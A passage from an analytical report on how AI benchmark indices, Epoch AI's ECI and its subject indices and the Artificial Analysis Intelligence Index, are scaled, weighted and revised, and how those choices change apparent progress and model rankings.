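Later preference measures don't always separate subjects. Artificial Analysis now rates models through blind pairwise comparisons of their work on tasks from 44 occupations, but it combines the occupations into one rating. A higher rating can show that a newer model's work is better overall without showing whether its analysis, writing or presentation improved. OpenAI's comparison did separate subjects, but it covered only one early reasoning model. Developers have since added more general requests to the training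 of reasoning models, so that model's weak result for language may not apply to later ones.

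## Splitting an index by subject: Math-ECI, SWE-ECI and a four-skill model

Single tests give patchy evidence about a subject, but an index restricted to that subject can link several of them. Epoch AI publishes two such indices using the ECI's own benchmarks: Math-ECI for mathematics and SWE-ECI for software engineering. Because of how Epoch AI scales them, comparing these indices with the general ECI can't show whether progress in mathematics sped up more than in other subjects in 2024, but they do show where individual models are strong.

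### Refitting ability on one subject

For Math-ECI, Epoch AI keeps the benchmark difficulties and slopes from the general fit and re-estimates each model's capability using only its mathematics test scores. It then scales the results to the same two anchor models as the general index. A model needs scores on at least two tests in the subject.

Epoch AI's documentation gives the example of a model with a Math-ECI of 160 and a general ECI of 155. Suppose two mathematics tests both have a slope of 0.1.

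| Difficulty of the test | Typical model with a general ECI of 155 | This model |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 62% | 73% |
| 165 | 27% | 38% |

The model's mathematics scores are what one would expect from a model with a general ECI of 160. It does less well on other tests, so its general ECI is 155.

The 5-point difference understates how uneven the model is, because the general ECI includes the mathematics tests. If mathematics has effective weight W in the general index G, and M and O are the model's levels in mathematics and in everything else, then to first order

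$$G = WM + (1 - W)\,O, \qquad M - G = (1 - W)(M - O)$$

If mathematics had a weight of 20%, the model's level outside mathematics would be 153.8, about 6 points below its level in mathematics. With a weight of 40%, the level outside mathematics would be 151.7, more than 8 points below.

These comparisons are always with other AI models. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) points out that the method reflects how hard tasks are for AI, not for people. A model with a higher Math-ECI than SWE-ECI may still be closer to professional level in programming than in mathematics.

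The estimates can rest on very few scores. To compute uncertainty intervals, Epoch AI typically takes 1,000 plausible sets of difficulties and slopes from the general fit and resamples the model's scores in the subject ten times for each set. If a model has only two scores, a quarter of the samples contain just the first and another quarter just the second, so if the scores imply abilities of 152 and 168, the 90% interval covers roughly that whole range. If the two scores imply similar abilities, the interval can be narrow even though two tests provide little evidence about a subject.

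Epoch AI built a third index, for cybersecurity, differently because the general collection has almost no cybersecurity tests. It added 34 cybersecurity benchmarks, fitted the enlarged collection with the older least-squares method, and then re-estimated the models' cybersecurity ability. A language index could use the same approach if enough old and new models had taken the same language tests.

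### Twenty points by construction

The two anchor models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024, fixed at 130) and GPT-5 (August 2025, fixed at 150), stand on either side of the arrival of reasoning models. If θ is a model's ability in a subject before scaling, its published value is

$$I = 130 + 20 \times \frac{\theta - \theta_{\text{Sonnet}}}{\theta_{\text{GPT-5}} - \theta_{\text{Sonnet}}}$$

Every index scaled in this way gains exactly 20 points between the two models, or about 18 points a year, whether ability in the subject rose quickly or slowly. The next table shows the effect on two hypothetical subjects. Both improve by 10 units in the year before the first anchor. In the year between the two anchors, mathematics improves by 40 units and language by 10.

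| | A year before the first anchor | First anchor | First reasoning model | Second anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, unscaled | 90 | 100 | 120 | 140 |
| Language, unscaled | 90 | 100 | 102 | 110 |
| Mathematics index | 125 | 130 | 140 | 150 |
| Language index | 110 | 130 | 134 | 150 |

The two indices rise equally between the anchors, although mathematics improved four times as much. In the earlier year, the scaling also makes the language index rise by 20 points and the mathematics index by only 5, even though both subjects improved at the same pace. A reader comparing the two lines over the full two years would conclude that language had made more progress.

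Epoch AI warns against such comparisons of long-term trends for this reason. The separate mathematics index it built for its April 2026 study has the same limitation, because Epoch AI scaled it to the same two models.

For Math-ECI, choosing different anchors would not solve the problem. Its difficulties and slopes come from the general fit, which has already adjusted them to the pace of each subject. Suppose that ability in mathematics, θ, rises by v units for each unit of general capability C, so that θ = u + vC. A test with difficulty δ and slope k on the mathematics scale then satisfies

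$$k(\theta - \delta) = kv\left(C - \frac{\delta - u}{v}\right)$$

The general fit includes only C, so it gives the test a slope of kv. If mathematics improves twice as fast as general capability, its tests appear twice as steep. When Epoch AI later estimates ability from these tests alone, the steeper slopes cancel out the faster progress, so the estimate rises at the same rate as general capability.

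### What remains comparable

Scaling an index does not change the ratio between its slopes. In the table, the mathematics index rises by 5 points in the first year and 20 in the second, a ratio of 4, which is also the ratio of the unscaled gains. For language the ratio is 1 on both scales. Comparing the two ratios would correctly show that mathematics sped up and language did not. Similarly, the general ECI rises by 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for others, and the ratio of about 2.3 would be the same under any pair of anchors.

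This works better for the April 2026 mathematics index than for Math-ECI. Epoch AI estimated that index's difficulties and slopes from mathematics questions alone, so the pace of other subjects could not affect them. Math-ECI can fail to show a real acceleration. Suppose mathematics kept pace with general capability until September 2024 and then improved twice as fast. Tests that separate only older models would get a slope of k, and tests that separate only newer ones would get a slope of 2k. Math-ECI would then follow the general index in both periods and would not show the doubling.

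A sudden jump is harder to hide, because the same test often covers models from before and after the jump and can have only one slope. Epoch AI says its subject indices can still reveal one-off jumps. The sizes of these jumps remain hard to compare between subjects. In the table, the first reasoning model gains ten times as much in mathematics as in language before scaling, but 2.5 times as much after scaling.

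Even a ratio within one index depends on the assumption that every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve. Lewis points out in *General capability* that without this assumption, the scores give only the order of the models, not the distances between them. Another curve that preserves the order could then make an apparent doubling of pace larger or smaller.

Errors in the anchors' own scores affect everything except the ratios. Epoch AI treats the positions of the two anchor models as exact, so any error in them carries over to the other models. If a subject's few tests overstated the gap between the anchors by 10%, every slope in its index would be about 9% too low.

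Epoch AI's online explorer also lets users design their own variants of the index, so they can easily leave out mathematics and coding. If these variants follow the method of the published indices, however, they would not replace a full refit without those subjects. The difficulties and slopes would still come from a fit that included mathematics and coding, and the anchors would still be 20 points apart.

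### Claude's strengths

The subject indices are more safely used to compare models with each other. In May 2026, Epoch AI used them to profile Anthropic's Claude models that had at least two mathematics scores and two software scores. Most generations, including the recent ones, had a higher SWE-ECI than general ECI. Claude models did worse in mathematics than their general level suggested, but the gap may be closing. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 both had a Math-ECI within 1 point of their general ECI, while earlier models were further behind.

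That narrowing means that Claude's mathematics moved closer to that of other models at the same general level, not that it improved faster than Claude's software engineering in absolute terms. The software advantage persisted into September 2026. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Claude Fable 5.1 then had a SWE-ECI of 167 and a general ECI of 164, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was strongest in mathematics.

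Differences of this size can change which model leads an index. If two models are 2 points apart overall, but one is several points better at software and the other several points better at mathematics, moving weight between the two subjects can reverse their order. The effect on the jump seen when reasoning models arrived is less clear, because a developer's usual strengths are not the same as the gains from reasoning training.

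### Whether the mix matters if abilities move together

There is evidence that models that are good at mathematics also tend to be good at other subjects, though this does not by itself show that the choice of tests in an index makes little difference. Epoch AI sorted 15 benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other subjects, and calculated how similarly each pair of benchmarks ranked the models that had taken both. A rank correlation of 1 means that two benchmarks put the models in the same order, and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.79 for pairs from the same group and 0.68 for pairs from different groups.

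So a model's rank in mathematics predicts its rank in coding almost as well as it predicts its rank on another mathematics test. The median correlation between a benchmark and the general ECI was higher still, at 0.90 (range 0.46 to 0.96), but that figure is less informative because the ECI includes those benchmarks.

Ranks, however, contain no information about distance. Suppose that five models, released a year apart, get these scores.

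| Model | Mathematics | Language |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 50% |
| Second | 20% | 52% |
| Third | 30% | 54% |
| Fourth | 60% | 56% |
| Fifth | 90% | 58% |

The rank correlation between the two tests is 1. Yet mathematics scores rise by 10 points a year up to the third model and by 30 a year after it, while language scores rise by 2 points a year throughout. An index made only of the mathematics test would therefore show a large acceleration, and one made only of the language test would show none. An ordinary correlation takes the distances between scores into account, but it would hardly help because it is still 0.97.

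A high correlation between two measures doesn't guarantee that both track the pace of progress well. Lewis's essay *General capability* reports a correlation of about 0.97 between the ECI and a list that numbers the models from worst to best. The list would be a poor measure of pace, because a company that split one large improvement into 100 small releases would make progress on it look 100 times as fast.

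The spread of release dates raises the correlations further. A model from 2025 beats one from 2020 on almost any test, so a comparison that includes both will find agreement even between unrelated skills. The effect is easy to calculate. Suppose that ability in two subjects grows at g₁ and g₂ points a year, that release dates are spread evenly over T years, and that individual models stray from each trend by a standard deviation of s, independently in the two subjects. The correlation between the subjects is then

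$$\rho = \frac{g_1 g_2 T^2/12}{\sqrt{(g_1^2 T^2/12 + s^2)(g_2^2 T^2/12 + s^2)}}$$

The table uses a scatter of 4 points.

| Span of release dates | Both subjects gain 10 points a year | One gains 15 and the other 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| 3 years | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| 6 years | 0.95 | 0.90 |

In this example, the two subjects are correlated only because both improve over time. Even when one improves three times as fast as the other, the correlation is 0.70 over three years, about the same as Epoch AI's median across subjects, and 0.90 over six years. The correlation depends more on the length of the period than on whether the subjects improve at the same rate.

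Epoch AI gives the same warning about benchmarks that cover many years. Its data for METR's time horizons run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, while Fiction.liveBench includes only models released since December 2024, so its ranking can more easily differ from those of other benchmarks. Some pairs of benchmarks also shared only five models, so few that swapping two adjacent models in one ranking lowers a perfect correlation to 0.9.

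Whether the gains were similar across subjects is a better guide to the jump, because an index adds up those gains. In the DeepSeek pair the gains differed widely, yet a set of models can include such a pair and still show high overall correlations.

### General capability and "Claudiness"

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for the patterns behind these correlations using principal component analysis. This method finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models, then a second sum that captures the most remaining variation, and so on. The analysis covered benchmarks from 2023 onwards and models with at least eight scores. It estimated missing scores from the five most similar models.

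The first component captured about half of the variation. All of its weights were positive and fairly similar, so a model that did well on one benchmark tended to do well on the others. Epoch AI interprets this component as general capability.

The first component still depends on which benchmarks were included. The squares of a component's weights add up to 1, so each square gives one benchmark's share of the component. Three mathematics benchmarks (Mock AIME and two FrontierMath sets) supply about 18% of the first component, and five coding and machine-learning benchmarks supply another 31%. Almost half of this "general capability" therefore comes from mathematics and coding. Including more language or image tests would have changed the weights and could have changed how models ranked on the component.

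Epoch AI compared the components with those it found in random data of the same shape. The second was borderline distinguishable from chance, and the rest looked like noise. Models with high values on the second component tended to do well on The Agent Company, OSUniverse and OSWorld, which test office work and computer use, and poorly on video questions, VPCT and the hardest level of FrontierMath. One of Epoch AI's staff recognised this pattern as typical of Claude. The five models with the highest values were all from Anthropic, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI.

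Reasoning models did not form a component of their own. The lowest five were GPT-5 and o4-mini, which reason at length, and GPT-4o mini and two versions of GPT-4o, which do not. This is only weak evidence that reasoning training raised all subjects equally, because reasoning models are also newer and better on most tests. The first component would therefore absorb much of their gain even if it was larger in some subjects than in others.

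Epoch AI considers two explanations for the dominant first component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on very different tasks, and developers can only improve all of them at once. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them because customers want models that do everything. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both.

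In a deep world, a jump in mathematics would be good evidence of a jump in other subjects, whereas in a contingent world it would mainly show where developers had put their effort. Epoch AI considers Claude's profile weak evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product. It considers the large sums that developers spend on specialised training data stronger evidence, but not conclusive. A direct test would use an unusual task that models had not been trained on, though outsiders rarely know what a model's training included.

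The second component also shows a problem with the scale's anchors, which have nearly opposite profiles. The June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the second most Claude-like model in the analysis, and GPT-5 was the least Claude-like. Suppose Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 1 point better at software and 1 point worse at mathematics than its general level, and GPT-5 was the reverse. Before scaling, the anchors would be 18 points apart in software and 22 in mathematics. Scaling would stretch the first gap and shrink the second so that both were 20 points.

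A later model with an ability of exactly 165 in both subjects would then have a SWE-ECI of 167.8 and a Math-ECI of 162.7. It would look stronger at software engineering than at math, as Claude models typically do, despite being equally able in both. This effect can't explain the difference between recent Claude and OpenAI models, because it would shift both in the same direction and GPT-6 Astra has the opposite profile. But it is a reason to compare the subject scores of two models of similar level, instead of reading much into a difference of 2 or 3 points between one model's two scores.

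### Four skills instead of one

In September 2026, researchers outside Epoch AI published a version of the ECI that gives each model four ability scores. They wanted to place people on the same scale as models, which a single score does badly because it can't rank people above a model on one test and below it on another. Science and engineering graduates solve 98% of the ARC-AGI puzzles but answer few GPQA questions correctly outside their own field. GPT-5 gets 66% on ARC-AGI and 86% on GPQA, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5*.

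The four-skill model gives each benchmark b a separate loading λ for each skill, which determines how much that skill counts. In a common notation, the expected score is

$$p = c_b + (1 - c_b)\,\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\left(\sum_{k=1}^{4} \lambda_{bk}\theta_k - d_b\right)}}$$

Here θ₁ to θ₄ are a model's abilities in the four skills, d is the benchmark's difficulty and c is the score from random guessing. A strong skill can make up for a weak one. For example, if a benchmark has a loading of 1 on the first skill and 0.5 on the second, a model with abilities of 2 and 0 has the same expected score as one with abilities of 1 and 2. The researchers also tried a version in which a benchmark required all its skills at once, but they could not get it to converge.

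They named each skill after the benchmarks that depend on it most exclusively.

| Skill | Typical benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2, VPCT |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Tests of hazardous chemistry and biology, GPQA, FrontierMath |
| Agentic capabilities | Remote Labor Index, SWE-Bench Pro, GBAEval |
| Legacy question answering | OpenBookQA, ARC (AI2), BoolQ |

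These skills don't match the usual subjects. Advanced mathematics shares a skill with factual knowledge of chemistry and biology, and VPCT's picture problems share one with abstract puzzles. A trend in the second skill therefore can't show whether mathematics improved more than knowledge, and the division between those two matters most in many indices.

A model with four abilities predicted scores much better than a model with one. The researchers held out some scores, predicted them from the rest, and summed the log probability densities the model gave to the true values. The table shows how far each version's total fell below that of the final version. The last column gives the number of different sets of skills that repeated runs found.

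| Version | Shortfall (± standard error) | Sets of skills |
|---|---|---|
| One ability | 1,000 ± 33 | 1 |
| Three abilities, both assumptions | 191 ± 14 | 2 |
| Four abilities, no extra assumptions | 107 ± 18 | 2 |
| Four abilities, human ordering only | 109 ± 17 | 2 |
| Four abilities, both assumptions | 0 | 1 |

Most of the improvement over the single-ability model came without the extra assumptions, which is good evidence that a single number leaves out real information. The human groups account for some of the improvement because their profiles differ so much from those of AI models, but they supply only about 50 of the scores, so they probably don't account for most of it.

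The evidence that there is more than one skill is much stronger than the evidence for these particular four. Only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark had a score, compared with about a fifth in Ho and colleagues' data. The model had to estimate four abilities for each test-taker from an average of about six scores. Many different sets of skills fitted such sparse data equally well, so the researchers needed two assumptions to choose between them.

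The first assumption ranks groups of people. An expert, for instance, must be at least as good as a skilled generalist in every skill. The second is that each release in a family of AI models, such as Claude Opus, improves on the last, and by more if more time has passed, unless the scores show otherwise. All ten runs found the same four skills only when both assumptions were used. Even then, four of the runs placed the human groups and 18 AI models differently on the agentic skill.

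The second assumption would tend to smooth out a sudden jump in 2024 where scores are scarce, because it pulls estimates for poorly measured models towards improvement in proportion to time. A jump could still be visible where the data are strong, but a smooth line in a sparsely tested skill would not rule one out.

The published trends also begin after reasoning models had arrived, so they can't show whether the pace changed at that point. To forecast when AI will match various groups of people, the researchers projected the record in each skill forward at its pace over the most recent year and a half, starting around March 2025. They saw no slowdown in that period and a possible acceleration in the agentic skill.

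Two of the skills would be hard to trace through 2024 in any case. The runs placed 18 models differently on the agentic skill, all from 2022 to 2024, so the starting level of that trend is uncertain. For legacy question answering, the gap is in newer models. Nobody had run the eight benchmarks that define this skill most clearly on any model released after mid-2024, so the positions of newer models came from the assumptions, and the researchers left the skill out of their forecasts. They propose running these benchmarks on current models, but models from mid-2024 and earlier already scored around 90% on most of them, so even complete results might show little of any later change.

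## The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index: chosen weights and changing contents

Artificial Analysis chooses the weights of its Intelligence Index by hand, whereas the ECI's weights come from a statistical fit. Both the weights and the tests in the Intelligence Index have changed often. Competition mathematics made up a quarter of the index when reasoning models arrived, but the index has had no separate test for it since January 2026.

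### From four exams to agent work

In December 2024 the index was called the Quality Index. Artificial Analysis's review of that year describes it as a plain average of MMLU, GPQA Diamond, MATH-500 and HumanEval (a set of short programming exercises). Version 2.0 followed in February 2025. Its seven tests were MMLU-Pro, GPQA, Humanity's Last Exam, LiveCodeBench, SciCode (programming problems from scientific research), AIME and MATH-500 (Artificial Analysis, 2025). The next table tracks the mathematics and coding tests through Artificial Analysis's published version history.

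| Test | Subject | Entered | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Mathematics | By December 2024 | August 2025 |
| AIME | Mathematics | February 2025 | January 2026 |
| HumanEval | Coding | By December 2024 | February 2025 |
| LiveCodeBench | Coding | February 2025 | January 2026 |
| SciCode | Coding | February 2025 | October 2026 |
| Terminal-Bench | Coding by agents | September 2025 | Still included |
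| FrontierCode 2.0 | Coding by agents | October 2026 | Still included |

Between February and August 2025, when o3 and several other reasoning models came out, two of the index's seven tests covered mathematics. By September, one of ten did. The index added a test of reasoning over long documents, AA-LCR, in August 2025, and two tests of agents, which carry out a task over many steps with tools, in September. In January 2026, version 4.0 added three tests, covering factual recall (AA-Omniscience), research-level physics and office work.

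The version history doesn't list the weights for versions 2.0 to 3.0. The table below groups the weights for four versions by content instead of by the company's own categories.

| Content | December 2024 | v4.1 (June 2026) | v4.3 (September 2026) | v5.0 (October 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Coding | 25% | 24% | 20% | 25% |
| Science and exam questions | 50% | 24% | 20% | 35% |
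| Office and customer-service work | 0% | 34% | 30% | 20% |
| Factual recall and avoiding false answers | 0% | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Long documents | 0% | 6% | 15% | 5% |

The index still includes a little mathematics, because Humanity's Last Exam has mathematical questions. Agent work has more weight than the row for office work shows, because most of the newer coding and science tests also have the model work as an agent. Together, all the tests that involve agent work had 50% of the weight in June 2026, 40% in September and 60% in October.

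Artificial Analysis made many of the changes because tests had become saturated, meaning that they no longer separated the best models. For this reason, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed IFBench, a test of following instructions, in June and GPQA Diamond in September. The company also wants tests that developers can't train for, so in version 4.2 it doubled the weight of tests with private questions or answers to 40% (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

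These revisions keep the index useful for comparing current models, but they make scores from different versions incomparable. According to Aigazine, an AI news site, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro shared the top score of 73 on version 3.0. On version 4.0, The Decoder reported 50 for GPT-5.2 and 48 for Gemini 3 Pro. A chart that joined the two versions would show both models falling by more than 20 points, although neither had changed. Readers also can't recompute the whole history on the current tests, because many older models were never run on them. Artificial Analysis' *o1-preview* page lists scores on only two tests, AIME 2025 and GPQA Diamond, and neither is still in the index.

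### GPT-4o and o1 under two sets of weights

On the Quality Index, OpenAI's original GPT-4 scored 74, GPT-4 Turbo 75 and GPT-4o 78, a gain of 4 points in the 14 months to May 2024. Then o1-preview scored 86 in September and o1 scored 90 in December. The size of this jump depends partly on which version of GPT-4o is the baseline. o1 leads the August 2024 version by 12 points and the November version, which scored only 73, by 17.

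OpenAI's published results show which tests the 12 points came from. They are a suitable source because Artificial Analysis estimated its o1 score from developers' claims, although it ran its own tests of GPT-4o. The calculation multiplies o1's lead on each test by that test's weight, first for the Quality Index and then for version 2.0, which weights its seven tests equally.

| Test | o1's lead over GPT-4o | Weight, December 2024 | Index points | Weight, v2.0 | Index points |
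|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 3.1 | 25% | 0.8 | 0% | 0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 22.6 | 25% | 5.7 | 14.3% | 3.2 |
| MATH | 20.5 | 25% | 5.1 | 14.3% | 2.9 |
| AIME | 65.1 | 0% | 0 | 14.3% | 9.3 |
| **These tests together** | | **75%** | **11.6** | **42.9%** | **15.5** |

The three tests accounted for nearly all of the 12 points on the Quality Index, and HumanEval for the small remainder. Mathematics contributed 5.1 points, slightly less than GPQA.

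Under version 2.0, the three tests with known scores already give a gap of 15.5 points, which is larger than the gap on the whole Quality Index, and AIME alone contributes 9.3 of those points. The remaining weight went to MMLU-Pro, LiveCodeBench, SciCode and Humanity's Last Exam. If o1's lead on MMLU-Pro and LiveCodeBench was as large as R1's lead over V3, those two tests would add another 5.4 points, for a total of about 21. These figures assume equal weights, but putting half the weight on the three exams of knowledge and science and a quarter each on mathematics and coding only lowers the 15.5 points to 14.5.

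Mathematics had a similar share in both versions, 25% and 29%. The gap grew mainly because GPT-4o scored much lower on AIME than on MATH, which left more room for o1 to outscore it. In a hand-weighted index, the difficulty of a subject's tests can affect the gap as much as the subject's weight does.

None of these figures accounts for the models' price or speed. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) says that o1 was nearly six times as expensive as GPT-4o and 30 times slower.

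### After the mathematics tests left

The table compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking off and on, using a later version of the index, and converts the gains from thinking into index points.

| Test in v2.0 | Gain from thinking | Index points at equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| AIME | 26.4 | 3.8 |
| MATH-500 | 9.7 | 1.4 |
| GPQA Diamond | 11.6 | 1.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 5.5 | 0.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | 3.4 | 0.5 |
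| LiveCodeBench and SciCode | 4.5 each (assumed) | 1.3 |
| **Total** | | **9.4** |

The total is approximate because it uses the gain on Aider, the code-editing test, as a substitute for the coding figure. With no gain in coding, the total would still be 8.1.

Dropping AIME and MATH-500 and averaging the other five tests reduces the gap from 9.4 points to 5.9. The published gap in April 2026, under version 4.0, was 3.9 points. On this estimate, removing mathematics accounts for about 3.5 of the 5.5 points by which the gap shrank. Other test replacements account for the remaining 2, including the addition of agent tests. Developers had probably trained an early-2025 model less for agent tests than for exams.

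This model's gain from long reasoning is therefore less than half as large on version 4.0 as on version 2.0. Both numbers are correct, but they average over different work. Version 4.0 is probably the better guide for a business that wants an agent.

### GPT-6 Astra on two indices

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 as the successor to GPT-5.6 Sol. Artificial Analysis and Epoch AI disagreed about how much of an advance it was, and Artificial Analysis soon got a different result after revising its tests. The first row below comes from Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), dated 3 September, the second from its version 4.3 announcement later that month, and the others from Epoch AI.

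| Measure | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index v4.1.1 | 61 | 66 | 61 |
| Intelligence Index v4.3 | 53 | 53 | 47 |
| ECI | 166 | 164 | 162 |
| Math-ECI | 170 | – | – |
| SWE-ECI | 164 | 167 | – |

Mathematics is the most obvious difference between the two indices, since only the ECI still tests it separately, and Astra's Math-ECI was a record. If mathematics had an effective weight of 20% in Astra's ECI, the model would score 165 on everything else. With a weight of 40%, it would score 163.3. If Fable 5.1 was as balanced as Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, it would stay at about 164 without mathematics. Astra's 2-point lead would then shrink to 1 point with the 20% weight, or become a deficit of 0.7 with the 40% weight.

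Mathematics could explain why Astra led Fable 5.1 on the ECI but not on the other index. It is a weaker explanation for the tie with Sol, because even at 163.3 Astra would be ahead of Sol's general score of 162, unless Sol was also weaker in mathematics than elsewhere. Astra also led Sol by 6 points on version 4.3, which has no mathematics test either.

Most of that change comes from the component scores. Two office-work tests, GDPval-AA and AA-Briefcase, produce Elo ratings, which come from comparing pairs of answers. Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from the rating and divides by 2,000, so a difference of 80 rating points becomes 4 points on a scale of 100. The table uses 2.5 points for three tests on which the company reported drops of 2 to 3 points.

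| Test | Astra minus Sol | Weight, v4.1.1 | Index points | Weight, v4.3 | Index points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding false answers | +41 | 4% | +1.6 | 5% | +2.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | +19.2 | – | – | 10% | +1.9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +6 | 12% | +0.7 | 10% | +0.6 |
| GDP.pdf (long documents) | +5 | – | – | 10% | +0.5 |
| Factual recall | +4 | 8% | +0.3 | 10% | +0.4 |
| AA-Briefcase | +4 | – | – | 15% | +0.6 |
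| GDPval-AA | −4 | 20% | −0.8 | 10% | −0.4 |
| 𝜏³-Banking (customer support) | −2.5 | 14% | −0.4 | – | – |
| SciCode | −2.5 | 8% | −0.2 | 10% | −0.3 |
| AA-LCR (long documents) | −2.5 | 6% | −0.2 | 5% | −0.1 |
| **Total** | | **72%** | **+1.2** | **85%** | **+5.3** |

The totals are close to the published gaps of 0 and 6. Rounding in the two index scores can account for up to one point of the discrepancy, and the tests without published differences could easily account for the rest. The calculated gap grew by 4.1 points. Three newly added tests, Terminal-Bench 4.0, AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf, contribute 3 of those points, and halving the weight of GDPval-AA and removing 𝜏³-Banking contribute most of the remainder.

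The largest contribution in either version comes from a change in when the model declines to answer. The hallucination rate, or how often a model gives a false answer when it should have declined, was 92% for Sol and 51% for Astra. Astra's accuracy on the same test was only 4 points higher. With a weight of 20% on avoiding false answers, the difference in hallucination rate alone would have put Astra 8 points ahead.

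Version 4.2 had appeared on 4 September, the day after the first Astra results, and already showed Astra 4 points ahead of Sol. The company said it had held back updates during recent launches to keep the index stable and had been building parts of version 5 for months. The timing is therefore poor evidence that the company chose the tests to suit Astra, but it shows how much a new model's standing can depend on the week someone checks the index.

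### Coding, scale and test settings

The two indices also differ somewhat in what they measure as coding. Astra scored 59.1% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and Fable 5.1 scored 52.0%, but Fable 5.1 led by 3 points on Epoch AI's SWE-ECI. Fable 5.1 also led Astra, by 70 to 67, on Artificial Analysis's separate Coding Agent Index, which runs each model in an agent program such as OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code. The choice of coding tasks, and of the program that runs the model, can therefore change which model ranks higher in coding. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has only 66 tasks, so a different selection of similar tasks could move a score by about 6 points through chance alone.

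The Intelligence Index also omits computer use, which the ECI covers through OSWorld. On the newer OSWorld 2.0, OpenAI reported 72.6% for Astra and 65.7% for Sol, a gain the Intelligence Index would not measure.

The disagreement is hard to express as one number because the two indices use different scales. Five points on the Intelligence Index are five percentage points of a weighted average, while the size of an ECI point depends on the choice of anchor models. The ECI values are also uncertain. In Epoch AI's trend data, the intervals for the leading models of spring 2026 extend about 3 points to either side, which is more than Astra's lead over Fable 5.1.

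Test settings also affect scores. Epoch AI uses a model's best result across settings, whereas Artificial Analysis scores each effort level separately. Effort level probably explains little here, because the score of 61 in Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)* is for the highest level. Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5.1 at the highest level "with fallback", so a second Claude model may have supplied some answers.

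The choice of grader also affects scores. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) changed the AI models that grade three of its tests and updated the customer-support test, while keeping the same set of benchmarks. Most models' scores moved by less than a point, but Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7. A change of that size couldn't produce the whole 6-point swing between Astra and Sol, but it could decide a close race for first place.

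For long comparisons, the limit on written reasoning matters more. Artificial Analysis lets non-reasoning models write at most 16,384 tokens per answer and gives reasoning models the maximum their developers allow. This is a fair way to test products as people would use them, but the gap between the two kinds of model then includes the effect of extra computation at answer time. Using one limit for all models would partly remove that effect.

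### Indices for professions

A single total can also hide large differences between a model's category scores. Raschka, a machine-learning researcher, splits version 5.0 into its four categories, each weighted 25%. Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral, had a total of 26.0 in early November 2026. It scored 40.6 in knowledge work, 31.7 in general abilities, 18.9 in coding and 13.0 in science. An index of only knowledge work and general abilities would give it about 36, and one of only coding and science would give it about 16.

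As an alternative, Artificial Analysis offers six indices for particular kinds of work. It sets their weights by how often each ability appears in the real tasks of a field, using categories of work activity similar to those in O*NET, a US database of occupations. The table combines the indices' components into broader groups.

| Index | Subject knowledge | Avoiding false answers | Reasoning exam | Agent office work | Long documents | Science and coding |
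|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance and accounting | 25% | 15% | 15% | 40% | 5% | 0% |
| Strategy and operations | 25% | 5% | 0% | 65% | 5% | 0% |
| Legal | 30% | 15% | 15% | 30% | 10% | 0% |
| Healthcare and medical | 25% | 10% | 10% | 40% | 15% | 0% |
| Engineering | 30% | 0% | 20% | 15% | 0% | 35% |
| Economics | 30% | 0% | 25% | 30% | 15% | 0% |

How much the same improvement raises an index depends on the field. A 41-point gain in avoiding false answers, the size of Astra's gain over Sol, would add 6.2 points to the finance and legal indices, 2.1 to strategy and operations, and nothing to engineering or economics. Giving it no weight in engineering is debatable, since an invented material property could be as harmful as an invented legal case, but users can see the choice and disagree with it.

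Weights tied to a job also have a justification that the headline index's weights lack. The headline index gives a quarter of the weight each to knowledge work, coding, science and general abilities, which is easy to understand, but no user needs exactly that combination.

The six indices are less specialised than their names suggest. The knowledge component is the only one that has questions from the index's own field in all six. All six also use AA-Briefcase, the company's general test of long office projects, so a model that improved at general office work would rise on every index, even if it had learned nothing new about law or medicine. Five use the same reasoning exam. Artificial Analysis also runs Harvey LAB-AA, a benchmark of 120 tasks on legal documents, and two sets of medical conversations, but it leaves them out of the legal and healthcare indices.

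These indices also cannot show which professions gained most when reasoning models arrived. The company began testing most of their components only in 2026, so measuring each profession's gains would require running GPT-4o, o1 and their contemporaries on the same tasks. A separate multilingual index covers 16 languages, and MMMU-Pro tests visual reasoning, but neither counts towards the Intelligence Index, which consists mainly of English text.

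## Checkable tasks and tests of judgment in 2026

AI progress seems to have sped up again in 2026, and most of the evidence again comes from tasks that a machine can mark. The clearest evidence comes from Anthropic, which tracks its models with its own version of the ECI. Results are more mixed on tests that need human judgment, and few of these tests have a long enough record to show a change of pace.

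### Anthropic's in-house index

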